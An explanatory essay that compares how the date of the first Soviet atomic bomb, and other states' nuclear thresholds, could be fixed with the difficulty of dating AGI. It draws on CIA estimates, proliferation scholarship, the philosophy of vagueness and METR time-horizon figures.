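# Dating a rival's arrival: why a nuclear test marks a milestone and AGI does not

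## The Soviet bomb and the AGI question

In the late 1940s, when the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb, its officials wanted to know when the Soviet Union would have one. People now ask when China will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work. In both cases, people expect a rival to reach a milestone on some date, so they look for a year as the answer.

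The resemblance between the two questions may be misleading. Anyone with the right instruments could check when the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and the officials who had tried to predict the date learned within weeks of the test that they had been wrong, and by how much. The question about China, as people usually put it, probably can't be checked this way, because no agreed event would count as reaching AGI.

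### What US analysts expected

In the late 1940s, the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), a branch of the new Central Intelligence Agency, was responsible for estimating when the Soviet Union would first produce a bomb. ORE wrote the US government's intelligence estimates, which are finished judgments for policymakers that draw on what all of a government's intelligence services have collected. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces ORE's judgments about the Soviet bomb. The first, dated 31 October 1946, was one paragraph in a paper on Soviet weapons in general. The analysts thought the Soviet Union might bring a bomb to the production stage sometime between 1950 and 1953, but warned that any forecast that far ahead was "at best educated guesswork". By 15 December 1947, they thought a bomb was doubtful before 1953 and almost certainly out of reach before 1951, though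 they declined to name a probable date.

The lasting wording came the following summer, in the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman dated 6 July. The agency's director, Rear Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, wrote that mid-1950 was the earliest date by which it was "remotely possible" that the Soviet Union would have completed its first bomb, and that mid-1953 was the "most probable date". The intelligence agencies of the State, Army and Air Force Departments had agreed, as had the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the American programme.

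A year later a joint committee of the same agencies kept mid-1950 as the earliest date. In his cover note to the estimate of 1 July 1949, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department called it the first to support what had been "educated guesses" with reliable intelligence. The new intelligence showed a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some reactors need in order to turn uranium into plutonium. Arneson explained that if the Soviets meant to rely on such reactors alone, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The mid-1950 date allowed for signs that they had already finished a plant for extracting plutonium. He added that because military planners used these estimates and wanted to err on the side of safety, the committee assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably fast. Even with that bias, the estimated date was too late. ORE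 last circulated the forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

The analysts were so far off because they had very little direct evidence of Soviet progress, so they reasoned from things they believed they could measure, above all uranium ore. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of it. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942, and would move from there at the pace of the American wartime project. That gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb.

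The analysts already had evidence against the ore figures. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was used only in nuclear programmes, to separate uranium metal from ore, and the quantity implied as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts trusted the surveys instead. The Soviets had been mining usable deposits in the Urals since about 1946, but Western intelligence had no direct evidence that those deposits existed. Steury writes that over the three years ORE's projections became "more precise but less accurate".

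### The test and its detection

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan at 7:00 a.m. local time on 29 August 1949, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. Stalin's government did not announce the test, and it did not know that the US Air Force had been running a network to detect foreign tests since the spring (Burr, 2009). Weather planes carried filter papers over the North Pacific, and technicians on the ground measured the radioactivity on the papers.

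On 3 September one of these planes, flying from Japan to Alaska, exposed a filter paper for three hours at 18,000 feet. The paper measured 85 counts a minute, according to an account in the CIA's in-house journal by Northrup, a former technical director of the detection office, and Rock. The alert threshold was 50, and until the start of August it had been 100. Earthquakes and other natural events had caused the network's previous 111 alerts. A chart left in the Washington analysis centre from Friday's briefing apparently still gave 1951 as the earliest year for a Soviet test.

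A second filter paper from the same plane gave a much higher count, and by the early hours of Wednesday the laboratory had found fission isotopes, the fragments left when atoms split. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, these could have come from either a bomb or a reactor accident. On Thursday morning William Webster, the defense secretary's deputy for atomic energy, told the Commission's general manager that people might interpret such indirect and technical evidence differently. Some might also find a Soviet bomb hard to accept simply because it came months earlier than most experts had predicted. Webster suggested a panel of outstanding scientists, and the two men agreed that Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, was the natural chairman.

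The worry had some basis. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, was among the advisers who thought the Navy's readings were either mistaken or the result of an accident.

Meanwhile the Air Force flew 92 sampling missions in two weeks and brought back more than 500 radioactive samples. The Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the Navy (which had been collecting rainwater in Alaska for the purpose), the British and the Air Force's own contractor all worked on the debris. The detection office concluded that the Soviets had set off a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August. Bush's panel, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, reviewed the evidence and agreed in a letter of 20 September. On the same day ORE issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

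Truman told the public on 23 September 1949 that there was evidence of "an atomic explosion" in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks", but he did not give the day (*Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*). The Soviet government, which had wanted secrecy, replied without admitting to a test and, according to Burr, tried to suggest that it had possessed the bomb since 1947.

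By the end of September, there were at least four views about when the Soviet Union had got the bomb: late August, two years earlier, not yet (if the debris came from a reactor), and probably 1953, according to a paper ORE issued three weeks after the explosion. Further evidence eliminated all but one of them. Chemists separated plutonium from the Alaskan rainwater and found the isotopic mixture that an explosion produces and a reactor accident does not. Analysts went back to acoustic recordings that had at first seemed useless and found weak signals at two stations. Burr reports that US intelligence was apparently able to fix the time of the test to within ten minutes. The evidence could converge because the test happened at a single moment, and this matters for the comparison with AI.

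A nuclear test has a date even if nobody detects it, and detecting the Soviet test was not automatic. In mid-September, with the samples already in the laboratories, the Defense Department's research board ordered a stop to further spending on the detection programme, and the Air Force office had to persuade the board's chairman to withdraw the order.

### Marking the estimate wrong

The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR*, a memorandum of 25 October 1949, compares the explosion, "around the first of September", with the July estimate, which had made mid-1950 the earliest possible date. The test came ten months before that date and so refuted it. The July estimate had also called mid-1953 the "most probable" date. That forecast allowed for an earlier test, so a single early arrival cannot strictly prove the odds wrong, although one nearly four years early counts against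 them.

Hillenkoetter took advantage of the gap between his agency's two estimated dates. On 17 October he argued before the congressional committee on atomic energy that the agency had been wrong by only a "few months", which is about right if one counts from mid-1950. The chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the estimate that gave mid-1953, and Senator Eugene Milliken called it a "very bad mis-estimate". They disagreed about which date to judge the agency by, but not about when the test had taken place.

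The test was also useful because it showed how far off the forecasts had been. On 29 September Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", which he could trace to estimates of the uranium supply that rested entirely on prewar geology. Without a test, the analysts would presumably have kept using those estimates for some time longer, since they had already had the calcium figures for two years and had not changed their minds.

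### "When will China reach AGI?"

Companies in the United States and China train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as programming problems or exam questions, on which each model is scored. New models come out every few months, and scores tend to rise. AGI refers to some range of capability within this progression, and people who agree about every score can still disagree about whether models have reached it.

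Suppose a government office estimates today that China will most probably reach AGI in 2029, and that year a Chinese company releases a model that does most office work well and proves difficult theorems but still makes mistakes a careful clerk would not. Investigators could collect much more evidence about this model than the Air Force had on its filter papers. But collecting more evidence could not settle whether the estimate was right, for three separate reasons.

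One difference is that ability rises by degrees, so somebody has to pick the threshold at which the milestone counts as reached. If a score is climbing by two points a month, moving the threshold from 80 to 90 moves the date by five months. The Soviet case also had a threshold, the 50 counts a minute that set off an alert, which the Air Force had lowered from 100 only a month before. But the radioactivity was only an indicator, a sign from which people inferred the explosion. Under the old threshold, the first filter paper would have raised no alert, and the bomb would still have gone off on 29 August. AGI has no separate event like the explosion, so moving the threshold also moves the date of arrival.

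Even if everyone agreed on how good is good enough, AGI would still be hard to date because it covers many abilities. A model may be far ahead of people in mathematics and well behind them in running a project for a month, and two countries' models may each lead the other in something. To name one date for "AGI", somebody has to decide which abilities count and whether strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Bombs also vary in yield, weight and whether an aircraft can carry them, but nobody had to decide how much each of these mattered to say that a bomb had exploded.

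Bush's panel had no power over whether the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, although Webster wanted eminent names on it so that people would accept the result. If its members had put the radioactivity down to a reactor accident, they would have been mistaken, and the Alaskan plutonium would have shown it. Nor did the Soviet government's hints about 1947 make 1947 the date. A panel on Chinese AGI would have to choose its threshold and its list of abilities before it could look at any evidence. Critics could show that it had misapplied its own standard, but not that the standard itself was false in the way that a date in 1947 was false. If a company announces that it has reached AGI and a rival government denies it, they may simply be using different standards, and neither has any obligation to adopt the other's.

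These three problems need different solutions, though they are easily lumped together as "AGI is vague". Two governments might agree to look only at programming and still disagree about the level required. Even if they agreed on both the abilities and the levels, a third government with a different list would have no reason to accept their date.

The contrast with 1949 needs qualifying, because not every question about nuclear weapons has a date. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. If US officials had asked when the Soviets would have a real atomic arsenal, mid-1953 would seem a reasonable answer, but people could still dispute how many bombs make an arsenal. The estimates could be checked against a date because they concerned a first bomb and the Soviets tested theirs, which a state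 with a bomb need not do. Some questions about AI also have dates, such as when a Chinese model will first score 90 per cent on a given benchmark, provided that somebody runs it. But an official who asks about AGI probably wants to know something larger, such as whether China's systems could do the work of its scientists or soldiers, and a benchmark score may be a poor guide to that.

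## What a nuclear test settles and what it leaves open

Hillenkoetter and the senators could argue about the CIA's estimate because they all took the explosion of August 1949 as the moment when the Soviet Union got the bomb. Most people likewise count a country as a nuclear power from its first test. Specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons have long known that this method is sometimes wrong. Israel has a large arsenal and no confirmed test. India exploded a device in 1974 but probably did not start making weapons for a decade or more. If countries also acquire the bomb by degrees, then the difference between the bomb and AGI must be more specific than that one is a yes-or-no matter and the other is not.

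### The case for the first test

*When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*, by the political scientist Hymans (2010), is the fullest attempt to defend the usual count. It borrows a procedure for checking whether a measurement captures what researchers intend. Researchers first define the concept they want to measure and explain why it matters. Then they choose an indicator for the concept and use it to score each country. If they run into problems with the scoring, they may go back and revise the concept.

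Hymans thinks that states with nuclear weapons differ in kind from states without them. He grants that a nuclear programme resembles a ladder, but he holds that one rung should be "marked in red", because even a few weapons transform a state's position in the world, with consequences that nobody can foresee. He points out that scholars argue about why states "go nuclear" but nobody asks why they "go aircraft carrier". His claim is about politics, and someone who thought of nuclear strength as a matter of degree, like national wealth, would have no reason to look for a sharp line.

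Given that concept, he finds the first test a good indicator. It is sudden, as the political change is, and usually public. Engineers can dispute for years whether an untested design would work, but, as he puts it, it is "hard to argue with several kilotons" of energy released in an instant. Diplomats have also written the test into law. Under Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the agreement by which most countries renounced nuclear weapons, a nuclear-weapon state is one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every party's rights and duties depend on this definition, so changing it would mean renegotiating the treaty. This is a reason to keep the indicator, but it doesn't show that the indicator is accurate.

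Hymans calls a nuclear test a signal of intent and capacity, not the same thing as the bomb. He thinks the test usually comes somewhat early, because a state that has just exploded a device still has to build weapons that its forces can use. He worries about states that never test. A test is not always technically necessary. The United States dropped a uranium bomb of an untested design on Hiroshima. It had, however, tested a plutonium design in New Mexico three weeks earlier, and Hymans argues that without that explosion American leaders would not have believed they had a bomb to drop. The first five nuclear powers all tested before they armed their forces.

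The count covers ten states that are generally believed to have either tested a device or deployed untested weapons since 1945. Seven tested first, or eight if South Africa secretly did so in 1979. Israel and Pakistan apparently did not. All four programmes under civilian agencies tested first, compared with three or four of the six under military control. His tentative explanation is that armed forces like offensive strategies, and an untested arsenal keeps the enemy guessing. He would therefore keep the first test as the indicator but flag any military-run programme that has enough material for a bomb. Ten cases are too few to support much of a theory, and he admits that other scholars might classify some of them differently. The count is more useful than the explanation, because it shows that the first test is a reliable indicator for most states and that the exceptions are few enough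 to discuss by name.

### Israel, South Africa and India

Going by tests alone gives the wrong answer for Israel, which Hymans writes has probably had operational weapons since 1973, and perhaps since 1967. Levite and Dalton (2026) report in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that by 1968 US intelligence thought Israel could assemble weapons very quickly by connecting the "last wires". According to intelligence leaked in 1970, Israel had enough plutonium for a weapon and components ready for quick assembly. Israeli governments have never officially acknowledged the arsenal, though several leaders have let slip remarks about it.

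Half a century later, the date of the first Israeli bomb is still known only to within about six years. By contrast, American analysts had narrowed the date of the Soviet explosion to a few days within a month of the test. The Israeli range could presumably shrink if Israel opened its archives, since there must have been some day on which technicians first had a working weapon, even if the people who know the date have kept it secret.

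It is uncertain whether Israel has ever tested a nuclear weapon. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean, of the kind a nuclear explosion produces. Hymans treats this as a possible South African test in which Israel may have taken part, and notes that if it did, Israel is no longer an exception. In *The Puzzle of Nuclear Status*, Hamidi (2025) calls it Israel's "alleged" test in one place and states as fact elsewhere that Israel conducted it. No government has admitted responsibility.

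South Africa built nuclear weapons without a confirmed test. In 1977, as Levite and Dalton recount, Soviet and American intelligence found that it was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, and both countries pressed it to stop. It had not yet produced any of the highly enriched uranium that a uranium bomb needs. It dropped the test but secretly went on to build weapons. The world learned of them officially in 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that his country had built six and had since dismantled them. An observer who waited for a confirmed test would have recorded South Africa as non-nuclear even while it had the bomb.

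India has too many possible arrival dates. In 1974 it exploded a device with a yield of perhaps two to four kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT) and called the test peaceful. This was less odd then than it sounds now, because governments had plans to use nuclear explosions for large construction projects. The treaty that makes Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone still expressly allows explosions for peaceful purposes, including with devices similar to weapons. But peaceful and military explosions use the same technology, and other governments were unsure how to interpret India's claim.

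Here are some answers to the question of when India became a nuclear power:

- 1974, if one explosion is enough.
- About 1986, when on the political scientist Itty Abraham's reckoning, which Hamidi discusses, India could have used nuclear weapons strategically in a war.
- Sometime from the 1980s to the early 1990s, when Levite and Dalton think it started to stockpile weapon components.
- May 1998, when it tested again and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state.
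- 1999 at the earliest, if the standard is a force that India could make ready in an emergency, because Hymans estimates that it needed at least another year of work after the 1998 tests.

The small yield of India's 1974 test makes the earliest date harder to defend. Hymans observes that explosions below about six kilotons have tended to leave technical doubts, and that Indian scientists afterwards thought another test was needed before the armed forces could rely on the weapons. He accepts that a small test may therefore show only that a country is close to becoming a nuclear weapon state.

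Hamidi goes further. She separates capability, meaning the technology a state possesses, from status, meaning whether other states recognise it as nuclear, and argues that a test settles neither. A state may have exploded the only bomb it had, and governments can exaggerate a test, as North Korea has done, or play it down. She therefore calls the test an "unsatisfactory marker". I think India's behaviour does weaken the claim that tests are hard to spin, but the Indian government was spinning the purpose of the explosion and never denied that it had set off a nuclear device. Calling the explosion "peaceful" would not have helped under Article IX, which covers any nuclear explosive device. India remains outside the official five because its explosion came seven years after the cut-off.

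### The device of August 1953

The dispute over India is about what status its nuclear test gave the country. A test can also leave people arguing about what kind of device exploded, as happened with the Soviet hydrogen bomb.

A fission bomb, such as the one the Soviets tested in 1949, gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb also fuses light ones, which takes temperatures that only a fission explosion can supply. On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union set off a device of roughly 400 kilotons, nearly twenty times as powerful as its first. Days earlier the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, had announced that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. American scientists collected the debris, as they had in 1949, and found that fusion had taken place.

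They also worked out that the design was not the one they had tested the previous November. In the American device, a fission bomb set off a separate second stage of fusion fuel, which lets designers make the explosion almost as large as they like. The Soviet scientists had wrapped layers of fusion fuel and uranium around a single fission core. Fusion directly supplied only a minority of the energy, and the design could not be made much more powerful. Many Western writers therefore call it a boosted fission bomb and date the true Soviet hydrogen bomb to November 1955, when the Soviets tested a two-stage device. The Soviet side reasonably replied that its 1953 device was small enough for an aircraft to carry, while the American device of 1952 was the size of a building, needed refrigeration equipment and was no use as a weapon.

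Both sides had the physics right. By 1953 they knew roughly how large the explosion had been and when it happened, and historians now know the design in detail. Historians can still date the first Soviet hydrogen bomb to either 1953 or 1955, because the date depends on how much of a device's energy must come from fusion, or which design it must use, to count as a hydrogen bomb. Further chemical analysis cannot settle that definition. The question was easier in 1949 because nobody had proposed a rival definition of a fission bomb that the first Soviet device might not have met.

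### Explosions too small to agree on

Apart from the 1979 flash, all these disputes begin from an explosion that everyone accepts took place. In 2026 the United States accused China of a test whose occurrence is itself disputed. On 6 February, DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the American government "is aware that China has conducted nuclear explosive tests" (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He gave one date, 22 June 2020, and said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He added that China had hidden its activities by "decoupling", a method that makes a blast harder for seismic stations to detect. He also repeated an older American finding that Russia had conducted "supercritical" tests in breach of its own moratorium.

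China denied the accusation, and the monitoring data did not at first support it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, and the organisation set up to enforce it, the CTBTO, runs some 300 monitoring stations around the world. On the day of the speech, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) reported that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the alleged date, and that it can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, some 3 per cent of the Hiroshima yield. Five days later China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published its ambassador's rebuttal, which relied on that statement.

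On 17 February, Floyd (2026) added that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 a.m. universal time on 22 June 2020. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and he could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. According to a brief by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, VCDNP (2026), US Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw described a magnitude 2.75 event recorded at a station in Kazakhstan as a "probable explosion", inconsistent with mining or an earthquake. He conceded that some countries might not fully trust American assessments.

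Yeaw did not give a yield. To decouple a test, engineers explode the device in a large underground cavity, so that the surrounding rock moves much less. In *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2026), Schneider reports Yeaw's view that this could muffle the seismic signal by a factor of 20 to 40 or more, and that the signal therefore does not reveal the size of the blast. Schneider, who favours renewed American testing, takes the charge as proved and thinks the two events may have been two detonations. Yeaw says he has seen evidence beyond the seismic signal, but the public has not. The Polish Institute of International Affairs reports in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) that no other government had confirmed the accusation as of 17 February. It would be rash to conclude from the public evidence either that there was a test or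 that there wasn't.

The United States and Russia also seem to disagree about whether very small explosions count as nuclear tests. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* quotes the official American reading of the treaty, which is that it bans any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, meaning one that grows by itself, however little energy it releases. The Russian definition, according to Schneider, apparently starts at one tonne of TNT equivalent, so an experiment that released half a tonne would be a nuclear test only under the American definition. When DiNanno accuses Russia of "supercritical" tests, he is applying the American threshold. The two governments could therefore agree on every instrument reading and still disagree on whether Russia had broken its word.

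This matters less for a state's first bomb than it may seem. Nobody doubts that China has been a nuclear power since it tested in 1964, and the 2026 dispute is about what it has done since. Small yields have left doubts, so a newcomer that wants to convince itself, its generals and its enemies that its bomb works has good reason to make its first explosion large. The CTBTO's network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Still, Hymans's 2010 claim that improved monitoring had made secret tests altogether impossible was too strong if the American charge is right.

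Something either exploded in 2020 or did not, and there is a known way to find out. The test ban treaty provides for further verification, including inspections on the ground, but only once it enters into force. Nine of the 44 countries whose ratification it needs have not ratified, including China and the United States, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Better instruments can also help. In September the Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing the Wall Street Journal in *WSJ*, described private talks in which American officials proposed radiation sensors and seismic instruments as a check on Chinese testing. The Americans have also blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to imitate a decoupled blast and learn to recognise one, according to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing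 Up A Tunnel Conventionally*.

### Wohlstetter's argument for an earlier line

A more basic objection, made by some strategists, is that a test comes too late for anyone to stop the state from getting a bomb. They would draw the line earlier, when a state has a "significant quantity" of fissile material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, treats this amount as enough for one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

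The argument goes back to the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who published it with two co-authors in 1979. Hymans quotes it at length. Its steps are roughly as follows.

1. Inspections protect other countries only if they give timely warning, and warning is timely only if a substantial time passes between the alarm and the bomb.
2. By buying or importing the right technology, a state without nuclear weapons can get within weeks, days or even hours of being able to use one.
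3. For such a state no substantial time remains, so other governments cannot act between the alarm and the bomb.
4. A state that can assemble a weapon quickly can also threaten a non-nuclear neighbour just as effectively as a nuclear power could.
5. Such a state therefore already has nuclear weapons in every sense that matters to others. In Wohlstetter's words, "in effect it has them".

Henry Sokolski and his colleagues later went further. They argued that since a significant quantity is strategically equivalent to a weapon, the NPT should be understood to forbid non-nuclear states from acquiring that much material, or even from owning plants that could produce it quickly. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, used to call states with that much material "virtual" nuclear-weapon states, able to develop weapons "overnight".

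Hymans objects most strongly to the claim that a state with the material can build a weapon quickly. An American official said that after you have the material, the rest is "basic chemistry, basic machinery, and a truck". Hymans thinks this grossly underrates the engineering and organisation that a weapon requires. He points to North Korea, whose first test was a near-failure, though American officials had assumed for years that it already had the bomb. If turning material into a weapon takes many months, there is time to act, and Wohlstetter's conclusion does not follow for a state that has material and little else.

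He also doubts that anyone can tell when a state has crossed the earlier line, a significant quantity, because there is no explosion to detect. Analysts have to estimate it from reactor records, imports and satellite pictures, and they are mostly guessing when they suspect hidden plants. American analysts had the same trouble in the 1940s when they inferred the date of a Soviet bomb from uranium ore. He thinks this uncertainty invites political abuse, and he has in mind the reports on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Sokolski's group also disputes the quantity itself, holding that the IAEA's figures are far too high.

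His remaining reply is about what happens when governments adopt the new standard. Wohlstetter's followers hope that states will avoid producing the material once everyone treats it as a bomb. But a lower standard could also tempt states that could never build a working weapon to claim to be nuclear powers. A country like Japan, which already has the material, might accept that the world considers it a nuclear power without its leaders ever having to make the frightening decision that, in his view, has held many states back. Both predictions are guesses, and he presents his own as one.

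None of this refutes Wohlstetter's claim that neighbours must behave as though the weapon exists if it really is only hours away. Most defence planners would probably agree. But Hymans shows that having a significant quantity is a poor sign that a state is hours away. The argument also leaves "substantial" undefined. Three months might be plenty for a government that plans to send diplomats or bomb a plant, but useless for one that hopes economic sanctions will work. So the two men disagree partly about engineering, which evidence can settle, and partly about whether it is worse to wait for a test and sometimes notice a bomb too late, as with Israel, or to count material and sometimes announce a bomb that does not exist.

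### A scale with no single line

Levite and Dalton avoid choosing between the two lines by putting the whole route to a weapon on one scale of six stages. At one stage, which they call a nuclear threshold state, a country could have its first nuclear explosive "roughly three to six months" after its leaders chose to build one. They stress that all the times are rough estimates.

| Stage | What the state has | Time band |
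|---|---|---|
| Nuclear latency | General technical capacity, with no weapons purpose | More than two years |
| Nuclear hedging | A weapons option, created deliberately and still reversible | More than six months |
| Nuclear threshold | A programme for fissile material, basic weapon work and possible means of delivery | Three to six months |
| Device nearly ready | Components for a device or crude first weapon, and improvised delivery | Weeks |
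| Weapons almost ready for delivery | Bomb cores and explosive packages, kept apart | Hours to days |
| Deliverable weapons | Assembled warheads on missiles or aircraft | Ready |

The scale measures both capability and intent, and a country can have the first without the second. Japan has had many of the necessary technical capabilities since the 1970s and, in Levite and Dalton's judgement, could probably develop weapons within months. By time alone it belongs near the threshold. But there is little public evidence that Tokyo has active plans for a weapon. Levite and Dalton define a threshold state as one that intends to reach that position, has a plan for going further if it chooses, and has some idea of how to use the position politically. A capable country without those belongs under latency, in a row labelled "more than two years".

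According to the study, nuclear capability includes fissile material, the design and assembly of a warhead, a means of delivery, armed forces able to handle the weapons, and a strategy. One state may have the uranium but no warhead design, while another has the design but too little uranium. The first could reach a crude device sooner, but the second could have a deliverable warhead sooner once it got the uranium. Which state is closer to the bomb depends on whether a crude device counts. Analysts mostly measure the time a state would need to produce one significant quantity of fissile material, because material is easier to count than expertise and no international body has a mandate to assess the rest. Levite and Dalton warn that this shortcut can be very misleading.

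According to the study, even competent and honest assessors are likely to disagree about how close a country is to a weapon. People inside a programme may never have put all the parts together, and so underestimate how hard it is. Some also have reason to flatter their superiors, as Iraqi scientists apparently did when they promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than they could deliver. Foreign experts tend to judge by their own country's experience, which may be decades old and reflect more caution than the newcomer will show. The boundaries between the study's own stages are also slightly unclear. Its chart uses the phrase "a screwdriver's turn away" for the stage that is weeks from a weapon, while its text applies the same phrase to India and Pakistan in the 1990s, which it describes as hours or days away.

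A test also has no fixed place among the stages. India exploded a device and then, on this account, stayed around the threshold for roughly two decades. South Africa passed through the threshold to a small arsenal without a confirmed test. Brazil dug two shafts for explosions and sealed them in 1990 without using them or acquiring weapons. Levite and Dalton conclude that analysts can learn little from testing about where a state stands near the threshold.

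Nuclear capability, like AI capability, develops by degrees and along several dimensions, so anyone who wants a single date for it must choose a standard. But most states that have developed nuclear weapons have set off an explosion that others could detect, and the date of that explosion doesn't depend on the standard. Those who say India became a nuclear power in 1974 and those who say 1998 agree that it exploded a device in May 1974, so they can also agree on whether a forecast of India's first nuclear explosion was right.

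When a state builds a nuclear weapon without testing it, observers lack a common date, and their answers range over years depending on what each counts as arrival. That makes the case more like the AGI question. But Israel's engineers assembled a first weapon at some point, and a document could one day show when, whereas no AI company's records could show when AGI arrived.

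## Dating a capability that rises by degrees

AGI covers many abilities, and even one of them, such as writing software, is hard to date. If everyone agreed on how to measure it, the score would still rise only a little with most new models, and no event like India's 1974 nuclear test would mark the day it arrived.

### No single step makes the difference

Philosophers call a word vague when it has borderline cases that no further facts would settle. The standard example is an ancient Greek puzzle about how many grains make a heap of sand, and it works just as well for software:

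1. A model that can manage only five-second programming tasks is not a capable programmer.
2. If a model is not a capable programmer, a model that manages tasks one second longer isn't one either.
3. So no model is a capable programmer, even one that manages tasks that take people a year.

The conclusion is absurd and step 1 is true, so step 2 must fail somewhere, but nobody can say where. Philosophers disagree about why. Timothy Williamson argues that there is an exact boundary but we cannot know it. If he is right, AI becomes a capable programmer on a particular day, and that day is harder to discover than the date of Israel's first bomb because no archive contains it. Kit Fine argues that the way people use a word is compatible with many exact boundaries, and that a statement is true only if it is true on all of them. On his account, "AI was not a capable programmer in 2015" is true, but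 a statement that it became one in a particular month may be neither true nor false.

Forecasters don't need to choose between these views, because under either one no observation would reveal the date. Fine's account does suggest a sensible answer, which is to give two dates, one for when a model passed the lowest level that a reasonable person would accept as AGI and one for when a model passed the highest.

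A committee can also pick a level, as legislatures do with adulthood. People don't mature overnight on their eighteenth birthday, but courts and polling stations need a rule, and age is easy to check. A country that chose nineteen would not have made a factual mistake. A committee could likewise decree that AI can write software once a model scores 80% on some benchmark. That would give a definite date, but the date would depend on the threshold the committee chose.

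### What it costs to move the threshold

The faster a measure rises, the less a higher threshold delays the date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an account of how the American AI company uses its own models, reports that the estimated success rate of its AI agents on real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. At that rate, about 3.3 points a month, someone who counts the ability as present at 40% would date it about three months earlier than someone who requires 50%.

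Many measures of AI grow by doubling instead. Suppose a measure stands at c0 today and doubles every T months. After t months it stands at

c(t) = c0 × 2^(t/T)

To find when it reaches a threshold c1, set c(t) equal to c1 and solve for t, which gives T × log2(c1/c0). A higher threshold c2 is reached at T × log2(c2/c1) + T × log2(c1/c0). Subtract one date from the other and c0 drops out:

gap in months = T × log2(c2/c1)

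The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two thresholds, and T is how long each doubling takes. Since c0 no longer appears, measuring today's models more accurately does not narrow the gap.

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred software tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task, usually six times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve predicts 80%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

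Claude Opus 4.5, which the American company Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, according to *The Autonomous Frontier*, an online book. METR put its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. If the milestone is "AI can do software tasks that take a person nearly five hours" and succeeding half the time is enough, the milestone arrived with Opus 4.5. If a model must succeed four times in five, the 80% horizon still had to grow by a factor of 10.7 to reach 4 hours 49 minutes. That is 3.4 doublings, which take nearly 14 months at four months per doubling. Changing only the required success rate therefore moves the milestone from November 2025 to January 2027.

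The 14-month gap depends on the doubling time, T. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. At the seven-month pace, the gap would be two years. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, put the doubling time at 3.6 months by November 2026, which would make the gap about a year. The faster progress is, the fewer months a disagreement about the threshold adds to the dispute over the date.

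### Whether the assumptions hold

The calculation assumes that growth is steady and that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. METR says the two trends are "very similar", which is true over several years but not from one model to the next. OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months before Opus 4.5, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures copied in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 50% horizon more than doubled between the two models, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The same calculation with GPT-5 gives a gap of about ten months.

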